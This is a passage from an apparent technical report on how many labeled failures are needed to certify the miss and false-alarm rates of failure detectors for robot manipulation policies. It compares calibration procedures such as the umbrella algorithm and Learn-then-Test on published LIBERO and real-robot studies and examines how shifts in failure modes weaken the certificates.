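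Every row certifies the same 5% miss rate at δ = 0.05. Going from 59 to 93 failures lowers the median false-alarm rate by five percentage points and the bad-case rate by fifteen. The bad case improves more because the threshold no longer depends on a single rollout. A better detector score helps more than the extra failures do. If the failure scores had mean 4, a threshold set at the lowest of 59 would typically raise false alarms on only 4% of successes.

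Whether a 23% false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how often the policy fails. If it fails 5% of the time, a hundred attempts contain five failures and 95 successes, and the successes set off about 22 false alarms. An operator who checks each alarm will find nothing wrong four times out of five. If the policy fails half the time, the same detector gives about 12 false alarms and nearly 50 real ones in a hundred attempts.

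A frozen threshold doesn't work well at this sample size. With these distributions, a frozen threshold that misses 1% of failures raises false alarms on 25% of successes, slightly more than the median for a threshold set at the lowest of 59 failure scores. It also has only a 55% chance of earning the certificate.

Relying on the lowest score also makes the false-alarm rate sensitive to label errors. If one of the 59 labeled failures is really a success, its score is probably the lowest, and the median false-alarm rate rises from 23% to 53%. An engineer who re-watches the recordings should check all 59. Checking only the lowest-scoring ones and discarding the successes among them would leave other mislabeled rollouts in the count, making the formula's n larger than the number of real failures.

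Fewer than 59 failures can certify a 5% miss rate only if the detector also raises some alarms at random. With 30 failures, setting the threshold at the lowest failure score certifies a 9.5% miss rate. Raising an alarm on a random 47% of rollouts as well lowers the certified rate to 5%. Under the same bell curves, the false-alarm rate is then typically 56%. Luo and colleagues make a similar point for average guarantees with their lower limit on false alarms.

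### The failure counts in recent studies

Detector papers from 2026 often record enough failures to support a certificate in simulation, but too few on physical robots. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao et al., 2026) tests detectors on four policies and two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa (kitchen tasks). *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag et al., 2026) tests MIND, a detector that separates a policy's internal activations into interpretable features, such as "the gripper is near the bowl". It covers three policies in simulation and one on a physical arm with a robotic hand. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, gives the lowest miss rate that each failure count could certify at δ = 0.05, which requires a detector that misses none of those failures.

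| Study | Evaluation set | Failures | Lowest certifiable miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | π0.5 policy, LIBERO | 58 | 5.0% |
| | VLA-JEPA policy, LIBERO | 103 | 2.9% |
| | SmolVLA policy, LIBERO | 139 | 2.1% |
| | GR00T policy, LIBERO | 231 | 1.3% |
| | VLA-JEPA policy, RoboCasa | 99 | 3.0% |
| | GR00T policy, RoboCasa | 119 | 2.5% |
| | π0.5 policy, RoboCasa | 190 | 1.6% |
| | SmolVLA policy, RoboCasa | 259 | 1.1% |
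| Ahmed and colleagues | Physical robot, pot and lid on a stove | 11 | 23.8% |
| | Physical robot, stacking cups | 14 | 19.3% |
| | Simulated bell press | 24 | 11.7% |
| | Simulated pot lift | 91 | 3.2% |
| | π0.5 policy, four LIBERO tasks | 77 | 3.8% |
| Ajith and colleagues | Physical robot, packing reels | 18 | 15.3% |
| | Simulated tool sorting | 12 | 22.1% |

The first set has 58 failures, one short of the 59 required for a 5% target, and its exact limit is 5.03%. It falls short because Rao and colleagues set aside 16 failures from each set to train SAFE, one of the competing detectors, and excluded them from every evaluation. With those 16, the set would have had 74 failures, enough to certify a miss rate of at most 4.0%.

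Rao and colleagues calibrated every detector's threshold on 50 successful rollouts and used the failures in their eight sets only to measure detection. This kept false alarms close to the intended 10%, with set averages between 9.4% and 10.1%, but did not control the miss rate. Their own score, which needs no extra computation, missed between 13% and 60% of failures, depending on the policy and benchmark.

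Most of these detectors are therefore far from the last column of the table, and more labeled failures would not bring them much closer. On the set with 259 failures, the researchers' score caught 77%. It missed about 60, so the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 28%, only five points above the observed rate. The highest detection rate in the study was 90%, by STAC on the set with 58 failures. STAC draws many candidate movements and checks whether they agree with the previous plan. It missed about six failures, so its limit is about 19%. To certify a miss rate of at most 5% on either set, the engineer would have to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

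MIND came much closer on the four LIBERO tasks, where it caught 76 of the 77 failures. Because Ahmed and colleagues had set its threshold on other rollouts, the exact bound of 6.0% applies. Certifying a 5% miss rate with one miss takes 93 failures. The monitor they compared it with used the raw activations and caught 95%, or all but four, for a bound of 11.5%. Both monitors ranked failures above successes almost equally well, but the three extra misses nearly doubled the certified miss rate.

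On the physical robot, the best monitors caught 8 of 11 stove failures and 8 of 14 cup failures. The binomial formula would give upper limits of 56% and 67% on the miss rates, but these are optimistic. The researchers scored each attempt with a monitor fitted on all the other attempts, so the counts combine results from many slightly different monitors. They also report the best of several candidate monitors.

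Ahmed and colleagues found that more robot attempts would not have produced a better monitor, since monitors refitted on 6, 10 or 14 attempts did about equally well. They attribute the weak results to short recordings, because the operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. Only 9% to 14% of the frames in these attempts came after the failure onset, compared with 64% to 66% in simulation with one of the other policies, where failures ran to the time limit. More attempts would still tighten the certificate, which depends on the number of labeled failures and not on how well the monitor learns. At the observed failure rates, collecting 59 failures would take about 100 attempts at each task.

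In another real-robot study, Seligmann and colleagues ran about 80 rollouts per policy on each of six physical tasks, which would yield 59 failures only if the policy failed about three times in four. They used 20 successes to set each threshold and note that a single outlier among the 20 can raise it a great deal, which makes the detector miss more failures. In a kitchen task with the π0.5 policy, one of their two scores caught just 1% of failures at its calibrated threshold. When the threshold is set from 59 failures instead, a single unusually low-scoring failure can lower it a great deal, which causes more false alarms.

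### Making a few failures go further

A scorer trained only on successes leaves every labeled failure for calibration but can't learn from failures. Rao and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much this affects detection. Their own score, which requires no training, applies to policies that turn random noise into a movement in several steps. It measures how much the path from noise to movement bends, since a confident policy's path is almost straight. Averaged over the eight sets, it caught 66% of failures, while SAFE, trained on 16 successes and 16 failures, caught 68%.

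Results varied widely around these averages. With the π0.5 policy on LIBERO, the untrained score caught 85% of failures and SAFE caught 80%, so the 16 failures would have been more useful for calibration. With the same policy on RoboCasa, SAFE caught 83% and the untrained score 49%. That gain matters far more than lowering the best certifiable limit from 1.6% to 1.4%, which is all that 16 extra calibration failures would achieve there. SAFE's results also varied more between repetitions, with standard deviations of 5 to 9 percentage points compared with 1 to 3. A team with only a few dozen failures in total should usually begin with an untrained or success-trained score and check the values it gives to failures. These should be failures from an earlier policy, because failures used for this check can't also be used for calibration.

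The untrained score can stay low when the policy fails confidently. In one failed rollout, the policy misread the instruction and turned on the wrong burner, but it was confident throughout, so the score stayed low. If the calibration set contains a few such failures, their scores will be as low as those of ordinary successes, and the certified threshold will raise an alarm on most rollouts. This makes the detector useless, although the certificate remains valid. Collecting more failures helps only if confident mistakes are rarer than the target miss rate, because a larger sample then lets the engineer set the threshold above their scores.

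The simplest option is to accept a larger α. The 14 cup failures are just enough for a 20% target at δ = 0.05, and the 11 stove failures are just enough for 20% at δ = 0.1. Whether a 20% miss rate is acceptable depends on how often the policy fails. If a policy fails in 5% of its attempts, a 20% miss rate means one undetected failure per hundred attempts. These two policies failed in more than half of their attempts, so the same target would allow more than ten undetected failures per hundred.

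Tong and colleagues faced a similar problem with public data from the Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass killings around the world. Only 60 of the 6,365 records preceded a state-led mass killing, and the method used half of these to train the classifier. The other 30 could certify a miss rate as low as 7.4% at δ = 0.1. For their best classifier, they suggested a miss-rate limit of about 20% if political scientists wanted to wrongly flag no more than 40% of the cases that did not precede a mass killing. The sample size allowed a stricter limit, but the two classes' scores overlapped too much for it to be practical.

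A parametric assumption, such as Gaussian scores, removes the minimum sample size, but the resulting certificate may be false if the scores have another shape. Tong and colleagues motivate their Gaussian method with a lung cancer data set of 181 patients, of whom 31 had mesothelioma. Without that assumption, certifying a 5% miss rate for mesothelioma needs 59 held-out cases, almost twice as many as the data set contains. Using all 31 for calibration would certify a miss rate of 9.2%, but would leave none to train the classifier. There may be no way to collect more cases of a rare disease, but a robotics team can usually run the robot again, so it has less reason to rely on an assumption it cannot check.

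A team can also collect failures faster by making the robot fail more often. The π0.5 policy rarely failed on the LIBERO tasks, so Ahmed and colleagues moved the objects by up to 13 centimeters and rotated them by up to 45 degrees. The policy then failed in 120 of the first 400 attempts, and they later recorded 78 more failures. At that 30% failure rate, collecting 59 failures takes about 200 rollouts. In Rao and colleagues' tests, a similar policy failed 3.7% of the time without these changes, and at that rate collecting 59 failures would take about 1,600 rollouts. A certificate based on the induced failures describes failures caused by displaced objects, and it applies to ordinary use only if ordinary failures produce similar detector scores.

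### From failures to robot time

A policy with failure rate f takes n/f rollouts on average to produce n failures. The table gives the average number of rollouts for a clean-record certificate at δ = 0.05.

| Policy fails in | 20% target (14 failures) | 10% target (29) | 5% target (59) | 1% target (299) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of attempts | 28 | 58 | 118 | 598 |
| 20% | 70 | 145 | 295 | 1,495 |
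| 5% | 280 | 580 | 1,180 | 5,980 |
| 1% | 1,400 | 2,900 | 5,900 | 29,900 |

If an attempt and its reset take two minutes, 1,180 rollouts take about 39 hours, or a working week for one robot and one operator. The number of failures varies by chance, so to be 95% sure of recording at least 59 at a 5% failure rate, a team would need to plan for about 1,440 rollouts. It may stop at the 59th failure, since the decision to stop doesn't depend on how many failures the detector missed.

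Stopping failed attempts early, as Ahmed and colleagues' operator did, saves time but leads to more false alarms. A shortened rollout has fewer steps in which the score can rise, so its maximum score is at most that of the full rollout. Calibrating on shortened failures gives a lower threshold, which triggers more false alarms. The certificate stays valid for full-length failures of the same kind, since the extra steps can only add alarms. It also covers the stricter requirement that the alarm come before the operator would have stepped in.

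When a policy fails less often, collecting failures takes more rollouts, but a given miss rate also produces fewer silent failures (failures the detector misses) per attempt. A policy with failure rate f produces about fN failures in N rollouts. If the detector catches all of them, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/(fN). Multiplying by f gives an upper limit of about 3/N on the rate of silent failures per attempt, however often the policy fails. A team that cares mainly about silent failures can therefore certify their rate directly by counting them across all rollouts. With no silent failures in 1,197 rollouts, the 95% upper limit is 0.25% of attempts, the same rate that a 5% failure rate and a 5% miss rate would produce.

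The direct limit has two drawbacks. First, it depends on the policy as well as the detector, so a policy that fails once in a thousand attempts would pass this test 30% of the time with no detector at all. Second, it applies only while the policy fails as rarely as it did in the test. If new objects double the failure rate without changing what the failures look like, the number of silent failures doubles too, but a limit on the miss rate still holds.

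## Bounding missed failures and false alarms at the same time

A detector that raises an alarm in every rollout misses no failures, so 59 labeled failures are enough to correctly certify that its miss rate is at most 5% at δ = 0.05. The umbrella algorithm reduces false alarms by picking the highest threshold the labeled failures allow, but it does not bound the false-alarm rate. A joint certificate states that, at the same threshold, the miss rate is at most α and the false-alarm rate is at most c. The certificate is false if either bound is wrong, and the procedure may issue a false certificate with probability at most δ.

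The two limits together also tell an operator how far to trust an alarm. If a share f of attempts fail, Bayes' rule implies that the share of alarms that are real is at least

f(1 − α) / (f(1 − α) + (1 − f)c).

Without a cap on false alarms, c is 1 and this bound is never better than f, the share of failures an operator would expect from stopping rollouts at random. Podolinsky and colleagues calculated a bound of 71% for their detector, VLA-TuG, using a detection rate of at least 35% and a false-alarm rate of at most 20%. About 58% of their calibration rollouts were failures, which raises the bound considerably. For a policy that fails in 5% of attempts, the same two limits guarantee only that at least 8% of alarms are real.

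### Testing one threshold against both limits

Suppose the engineer has already fixed the threshold, and the detector misses k of n calibration failures and raises false alarms on j of m successful rollouts. For each type of error, the p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the true rate were exactly at its limit. With limits of α on the miss rate and c on the false-alarm rate, the p-values are P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) and P(Bin(m, c) ≤ j). The threshold passes if both are at most δ.

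This test doesn't need to divide δ between the two errors. A bad threshold exceeds at least one of the limits, and the test for that limit passes it with probability at most δ. Requiring it to pass the other test too can only lower that probability. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any number of error rates. Yang and Wang instead gave half of δ to each of the two bounds on their image-restoration gate. That is stricter than a pass-or-fail decision on a fixed gate requires, but it is the right choice for publishing two bounds that must hold at the same time.

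### Searching a grid with Learn-then-Test

Usually the engineer still has to find the threshold. Learn-then-Test, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, starts with a finite list of candidate thresholds fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. It computes a p-value for each candidate, then decides which to accept by a rule that keeps the probability of accepting any bad candidate at or below δ. This guarantee covers all the accepted thresholds at once, so the engineer may use the same data to choose among them.

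The simplest such rule divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds. A better one tests them in a fixed order, each at level δ, and stops at the first that fails. This rule can accept a bad threshold only if it accepts the first bad one it reaches, which happens with probability at most δ however many candidates there are. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) uses a fixed order like this for 41 candidate thresholds.

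A single walk works well for one error because one end of the list is safe. With two errors, neither end is safe, because the detector alarms on every success at the lowest threshold and misses every failure at the highest. Any acceptable thresholds lie in between, so a walk that starts at either end stops at its first step. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow several walks from different starting points and divide δ by the number of starts.

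Podolinsky and colleagues applied this version to VLA-TuG. They test 181 thresholds, from about 0.0001 to 0.9999, from low to high. They count early misses and use the larger of the two exact binomial p-values. With 40 starts and δ = 0.1, each walk accepts a threshold only if its p-value is at most 0.0025. They then use the accepted threshold that detects the most calibration failures in time, which in practice is one of the lowest. An operator who cares more about false alarms could use the highest accepted threshold under the same guarantee. If no threshold passes, the method abstains.

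### The cost of forty starts

With this little data, testing at a level of 0.0025 makes it harder to certify low error rates. If a detector misses none of 100 failures, the exact upper limit on its miss rate is 2.3% at δ = 0.1 and 5.8% at δ = 0.0025. With 80 successes and a 10% cap on the false alarm rate, a single test at 0.1 allows four false alarms, while a walk at 0.0025 allows one. To certify a 5% miss rate, a walk needs at least 117 failures with no misses, compared with 45 for the single test. The VLA-TuG calibration sets had 92 to 120 failures, so only the largest could have supported a claim of 95% early detection, and only if the detector missed none of them.

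Dividing δ by all 181 thresholds would have been worse still, giving a limit of 7.2% when the detector misses none of 100 failures. But evenly spaced starts are four or five grid steps apart, so a narrow band of acceptable thresholds can fall between two of them and go unnoticed.

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, avoid multiple starts by splitting the calibration data. They use the first part to discard every setting that another setting beats on all counts, and to rank the rest from most to least promising. They then test the ranked settings on the second part in a single walk, using all of δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar split. If 100 failures are divided equally and the detector misses none in the second half, the limit on its miss rate is 4.5%. This is lower than 5.8% but still about twice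 the limit for a threshold fixed in advance.

### A simpler procedure for one threshold

A detector with a single threshold needs neither the walks nor the split. The following procedure is derived here from the proof behind the umbrella algorithm and does not appear in either paper. It works because raising the threshold can only add misses and remove false alarms.

1. Run the umbrella algorithm on the n failure scores with δ/2 in place of δ, and call the threshold it returns the upper limit.
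2. Sort the m success scores from highest to lowest. Find the largest rank b for which P(Bin(m, c) ≤ b − 1) ≤ δ/2, and call the b-th highest score the lower limit.
3. If the lower limit is below the upper limit, use any threshold above the lower limit and no higher than the upper one. Otherwise abstain. Abstain also if either limit does not exist.

With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the miss rate at the upper limit is at most α, and it is no higher at any lower threshold. Also with probability at least 1 − δ/2, at most a fraction c of successes score above the lower limit, so the false alarm rate is at most c at every higher threshold. Both bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the engineer can choose any threshold between the two limits after looking at the data.

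The table compares the procedures for 100 failures and 80 successes at δ = 0.1.

| Procedure | Level for each test | Miss rate certified with no misses | Misses allowed, 10% target | False alarms allowed, 10% cap | False alarms allowed, 20% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold fixed in advance | 0.1 | 2.3% | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Upper and lower limits | 0.05 | 3.0% | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Walks from 40 starts | 0.0025 | 5.8% | 2 | 1 | 6 |

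Suppose, for example, that success and failure scores follow bell curves with means 0 and 4, each with standard deviation 1. At a threshold of 2, both error rates are 2.3%, well below the 10% limits. With 100 failures and 80 successes, the two-limit procedure certifies a threshold at 10% for both errors in about 97% of calibration sets. The 40 walks can do so in only about half. If the means are 3 apart, some thresholds still meet both limits, but even the two-limit procedure usually abstains.

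The same reasoning shows that VLA-TuG's procedure is much safer than its stated guarantee. As with the ranks in the umbrella algorithm, thresholds with too many misses can pass the miss test only if a single chance event occurs, and that event has probability at most 0.0025. The same holds for false alarms, so the probability of accepting any bad threshold is at most 0.005. This is one-twentieth of the δ that Podolinsky and colleagues allowed, because they corrected for 40 separate chances of error when there are only two.

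#### When no threshold satisfies both limits

Take the mushroom task's ten invented failures and ten invented successes, and suppose the user limits both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate to 40%, with δ = 0.1. The detector can then miss at most one of the failures, so the threshold can't be higher than the second-lowest failure score, 0.48. It can raise at most one false alarm, so the threshold must be above the second-highest success score, 0.60. No threshold meets both conditions, so the procedure abstains.

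The engineer could still use the two limits separately. The detector stays silent if the maximum score is below 0.48, raises an alarm if it is above 0.60, and asks a person to check if it is in between. Silent failures and false alarms are then each certified at 40% or less, with the same δ. In this sample the person would check four of the 20 rollouts, two of them failures. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) develops the general theory of classifiers that abstain on individual cases to keep each class's error below its own limit. This approach suits a robot only if someone is available to answer and waiting for the answer is safe.

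#### Dividing the risk unequally

Engineers need not split δ equally between the two tests, as long as they fix the split in advance. Most policies worth deploying succeed more often than they fail, so successes are usually easier to collect. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the miss test gets 0.09 of it. The minimum number of failures for a 5% miss-rate target then falls from 59 to 47, and the upper limit on the miss rate when the detector catches all of 30 failures falls from 9.5% to 7.7%. But the minimum number of successes for a 10% false-alarm cap rises from 29 to 44.

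#### Where Learn-then-Test is still needed

The simple procedure fails when a detector has several settings, such as two scores with a threshold each. Raising one threshold while lowering the other can move either error in either direction, so the settings have no single order from safest to riskiest. Learn-then-Test handles such cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on an image classifier that uses one threshold to reject unfamiliar images and another to list the possible classes of the rest. They required that it reject at most 5% of familiar images and leave the right class out of at most 1% of its lists. The method passes the allowed risk from each accepted pair of thresholds to its neighbours. Over 1,000 random splits with 8,000 calibration images, the chosen pair broke a limit about 10% of the time, matching δ = 0.1, so the method was barely more cautious than it had to be. The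 classifier also rejected more than 99% of the unfamiliar images. A robotics team with a hundred failures could use the same method, but would probably find few pairs that pass.

### What VLA-TuG certified

Podolinsky and colleagues tested joint calibration on 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark. They trained and calibrated the detector 14 times, holding out some tasks each time. In three runs the held-out tasks were new but could resemble the training tasks, in three they were new combinations of familiar elements, and in eight they required a skill absent from training. Each run had 92 to 120 calibration failures and 66 to 90 calibration successes. The researchers measured both error rates on new rollouts of the seen tasks, to which the guarantee applies, and on the held-out tasks, to which it does not.

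They set seven false-alarm caps from 10% to 50%. For each cap, they tried early-detection floors from 10% to 95% in steps of five points and reported the highest floor that at least half of the runs could certify. Choosing the floor after seeing which ones pass would normally add to the risk, but the stated 10% leaves room for this, since the chance that one run falsely certifies any of the 18 floors or breaks any of the seven caps is at most 25 × 0.0025 = 6.25%.

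The table shows the resulting pairs. The false-alarm rates are averages over the certified runs, and the last two columns count the runs that met each target on the held-out tasks.

| False-alarm cap | Early-detection floor | Runs certified | False alarms, seen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Cap met, unseen tasks | Floor met, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | – | – | – |
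| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% | 9.8% | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 15.5% | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 12.4% | 22.7% | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 24.5% | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 24.1% | 43.3% | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% | 59.2% | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

These floors are low. A floor of 35% allows 65% of failures to go without a timely alarm, and even with false alarms capped at 50%, the certified early miss rate is 35%. An operator could rely on these certificates to catch most failures before they happen only if up to half of the successful attempts could be interrupted. Part of the shortfall comes from the detector. On seen tasks, a threshold with about 19% false alarms caught 73% of failures in time on average, so a 95% floor could not be certified at a 20% cap with any amount of calibration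 data.

The rest comes from the small samples and the 40 starts. To certify a floor of 35% at the 0.0025 level, a run with 100 failures must catch at least 50 in time and raise at most six false alarms on 80 successes. The two-limit procedure would accept 44 catches and nine false alarms. At that false alarm rate of 11%, an average run catches roughly 58% of failures in time, going by the rates in the paper. The lower limit would then be about 49%, enough to certify a floor of 45%, whereas the walks certified 35%. This rough interpolation suggests that the starts lower the certified detection rate by about ten percentage points.

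#### Seen tasks

Both targets held on the seen tasks in every certified run, as the theory predicts. This was a mild test, because the thresholds left plenty of room. At the 15% cap, for example, the false-alarm rate averaged 5.3%, and the detector caught 39% of failures in time, compared with the required 15%. There were also few runs. Even if each certified run had the full 10% chance of a false certificate, both targets would hold in seven runs in a row 48% of the time.

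The researchers compared these results with max-conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the successes alone. It always returns a threshold, but it met its false-alarm target on seen tasks in only 57% to 71% of runs, and the researchers conclude that such methods can give a false sense of safety. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the conformal method guarantees only an average false-alarm rate. Its averages were 9.3% for a 10% target, 19.2% for 20% and 25.1% for 25%, which is consistent with that guarantee.

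The ability to abstain is an advantage because a team learns before deployment when its detector and data can't support the requested rates. The team can then collect more rollouts, improve the score or relax a target. Four to seven of the 14 runs abstained, returning no threshold, at caps of 15% to 50%, and all 14 did at 10%.

#### Unseen tasks

On the held-out tasks, 40% to 86% of certified runs met the false-alarm cap and 57% to 90% met the early-detection floor. The paper reports these two shares separately. With the cap set at 20%, five of seven runs met the cap and four met the floor, so at most four met both. By comparison, max-conformal thresholds met caps of 15% and above in at most 21% of runs on these tasks.

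Most of this difference seems to come from stricter thresholds. At the 20% cap, the certified thresholds had a false-alarm rate of 10.4% on seen tasks and 15.5% on unseen ones. The max-conformal thresholds with a 10% target had similar rates, 9.3% and 15.6%. At higher rates, false alarms rose from 24.1% to 43.3% with the certified thresholds and from 25.1% to 48.7% with the others. New tasks therefore increased false alarms about equally with either method, and the certified thresholds stayed under their caps more often because they had started further below them. (The certified averages also leave out the runs that abstained, which may have been the harder ones.) The stricter thresholds also caught fewer failures in time. On seen tasks, the certified thresholds caught 58% at the 20% cap, compared with 73% for max-conformal. At the 50% cap, their false-alarm rate on unseen tasks still averaged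 59.2%, above the cap.

Podolinsky and colleagues describe these shares as trends rather than precise rates. The three runs with new tasks shared one set of held-out tasks, and the three with new combinations shared another, so the 14 runs contain only ten different sets of unseen tasks.

#### Labels and missing data

Whether a failure counts as an early miss depends on its onset, which Gemini, the commercial video model that labeled the rollouts, marked to a single frame. If Gemini tends to mark onsets too late, alarms that came after the mistake count as early, and the certified detection rate is too high. To test how sensitive their results are to onset timing, the researchers moved every onset two seconds later without changing the thresholds. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, the area under VLA-TuG's early-detection curve rose by 2.1 to 2.4 points, less than for a competing detector. This suggests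 that moderate timing errors have little effect on the comparison between detectors, but the researchers did not recompute the certificates with the shifted labels.

The researchers attempted no joint certificates on the real robot arm or on LIBERO-10, a smaller simulated benchmark with only a few tens of failures per split. Each real-robot run had 12 to 14 calibration successes. Even with no false alarms, so few successes can certify an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of 35% to 39% at best with 40 starts, or 19% to 22% with the two-limit procedure. Successes were unusually scarce because the policy had completed only 145 of its 399 attempts, and each run set aside about a tenth of its rollouts on seen tasks for calibration. Calibrating on all 145 successes would have required a score trained on other data.

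## When deployment failures differ from the labeled ones

The certified limit on the miss rate holds in deployment only if failures there come from the same distribution as the labeled ones. The calibration procedure cannot detect when they don't, so a team with enough labeled failures, accurate labels and a correctly chosen threshold can still deploy a detector whose miss rate is several times that limit.

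### What has to hold

The average guarantee requires only that the next deployment failure be exchangeable with the calibration failures. The certificate's binomial calculation also requires the calibration failures to be independent draws from one source and the deployment failure to come from that same source.

Both conditions concern failures only. If successful attempts start to look different, false alarms may become more common, but the miss rate stays the same. The miss rate also stays the same if the policy fails more or less often, as long as its failures get the same range of scores. Detectors calibrated on successes are instead vulnerable to changes in successes. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets a threshold on successful rollouts and applies it unchanged to altered versions of the tasks. Its guarantee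 covers only successes on the original tasks, so it would not hold for a new kind of success.

Deployment failures need to match the labeled ones in their distribution of detector scores, not in everything the cameras record. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds the harm from a mismatch by the distance between score distributions, which is never larger than the distance between the full data distributions and is often much smaller. A new tablecloth, for example, does no harm if it doesn't affect the scores. Only a shift towards lower scores is dangerous. If deployment failures are more blatant than the labeled ones, the certificate is more cautious than necessary.

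### A new mix of failure modes

Failure detectors do not catch all kinds of failure equally well. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, uses two monitors for this reason. One looks for erratic behavior, measured by how consistent the policy's successive plans are, and the other uses a vision-language model to notice when a task is not progressing. A detector's overall miss rate is therefore an average over failure modes, weighted by how common each one is:

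miss rate = Σ pⱼ · mⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of failures that belong to mode j and mⱼ is the miss rate within that mode. If the shares change to qⱼ and the mⱼ stay the same, the miss rate changes by Σ (qⱼ − pⱼ) · mⱼ. A mode that becomes more common adds at most its growth to this sum, since mⱼ is at most 1, and a mode that becomes less common adds nothing. The miss rate therefore rises by at most the total growth of the growing modes. This quantity is the total variation distance between the two mixes, ½ Σ |qⱼ − pⱼ|.

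The mix of failure modes can vary a great deal. Podolinsky and colleagues sorted the failures of two policies into ten modes. They did this for both policies on LIBERO-10, with the main camera partly blocked in half of the episodes, and for GR00T also on LIBERO-X and on the real arm.

| Failure mode | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, LIBERO-X | GR00T, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck or no progress | 24.5% | 30.2% | 14.1% | 12.2% |
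| Object knocked over, pushed away or dropped | 18.2% | 17.8% | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| Wrong final placement | 13.6% | 16.0% | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Failed grasp | 17.3% | 13.0% | 9.0% | 56.7% |
| Container not opened or closed | 7.3% | 9.5% | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| Wrong destination | 13.6% | 8.9% | 12.3% | 0% |
| Wrong object | 0% | 1.8% | 37.0% | 1.2% |
| Button or knob not worked | 2.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Too slow | 2.7% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
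| Other | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Number of failures | 110 | 169 | 1,258 | 254 |

By new calculations from these shares, the two policies' failure mixes on LIBERO-10 are about 12 percentage points apart. GR00T's mixes are 39 points apart between LIBERO-10 and LIBERO-X, and 53 points apart between LIBERO-X and the real arm. Part of each distance is sampling noise. Two random samples of 110 and 169 failures from the same mix would differ by about 12 points on average, so the 12-point gap between the policies is no evidence that they fail differently. Noise alone would put the LIBERO-X and real-arm samples about 7 points apart.

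A certified miss rate of 5% could therefore become 17% after a shift of 12 points and 58% after a shift of 53. The second figure is a worst case, but the miss rate can also rise a lot in less extreme cases. Suppose a detector misses 60% of wrong-object picks, because the policy makes them confidently, and 2% of all other failures (both rates are invented). On the real arm's mix of failures, its miss rate is 2.7%, and a team with enough labeled failures could certify 5%. On the LIBERO-X mix, its miss rate is 23%.

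The certificate can tighten the bound. A detector that misses at most 5% of LIBERO-X failures can't miss every failed grasp, because failed grasps are 9% of them. In the worst case, it misses all the rollouts that are too slow and about half of the failed grasps, since the shares of these modes grow the most on the real arm. Its miss rate there would be 32%, well below the 58% bound. The certificate helps much less when the detector is certified on the real arm and then used on LIBERO-X. Wrong-object picks are only 1.2% of the real arm's failures, so a detector could miss every one of them and still meet its 5% certificate. Its miss rate on the LIBERO-X mix could then reach 56%.

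A change in the mix of failure types may affect early misses even more. On LIBERO-X, mistakes became apparent an average of 5.8 seconds into the rollout for wrong-object failures, 12.0 seconds for failed grasps, and 21.9 seconds for wrong placements. A detector has far less time to raise an alarm when most failures begin early.

All of these bounds assume that scores within a mode have the same distribution in deployment as in the labeled failures. This is doubtful with only ten modes. Failing to grip a mushroom and failing to grip a heavy bowl are both failed grasps, but they may produce quite different scores.

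### Certifying each mode, or reweighting them

If the miss rate is at most 5% in every mode, it is at most 5% for any mix of those modes. To certify the bound in every mode, a team runs the umbrella algorithm separately on each mode's calibration failures and uses the lowest of the resulting thresholds. The risk δ doesn't have to be divided among the modes, because the final threshold is too high for some mode only if it is too high for the mode that needs the lowest threshold. That mode's own calibration sets a threshold that is too high with probability at most δ.

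Certifying each mode takes 59 failures at α = δ = 0.05, or 590 for ten equally common modes. Failures from rare modes take much longer to collect. On LIBERO-X, seven of the ten modes have at least 59 failures, one of them with exactly 59. If a team used all 1,258 failures for calibration, with a score trained on other data, it could certify those seven. The other three modes make up about 2% of failures, so even if the detector missed all of them and 5% of the rest, its overall miss rate would be about 7%. On the real arm, only the failed-grasp mode has more than 59 failures. The next most common mode has 31, enough to certify a miss rate of at most 9.2%. Using the lowest per-mode threshold also causes more false alarms, and a single mode that the score handles poorly sets the threshold for all of them.

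Reweighting needs fewer failures but more knowledge of the deployment mix. Each calibration failure is weighted by how much more common its mode is in deployment than in calibration. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) uses these weights for rejection sampling. It keeps each calibration example with a probability proportional to its weight, so the remaining examples resemble a random sample from deployment, and then computes an ordinary high-probability guarantee. In its basic form, the method needs the true weights and an upper limit on them. To turn the LIBERO-X mix into the real arm's, failed grasps need a weight of 6.3. Ignoring the few rollouts that were too slow, rejection sampling would leave about 16 of 100 LIBERO-X failures, which can certify a miss rate of 17% at best.

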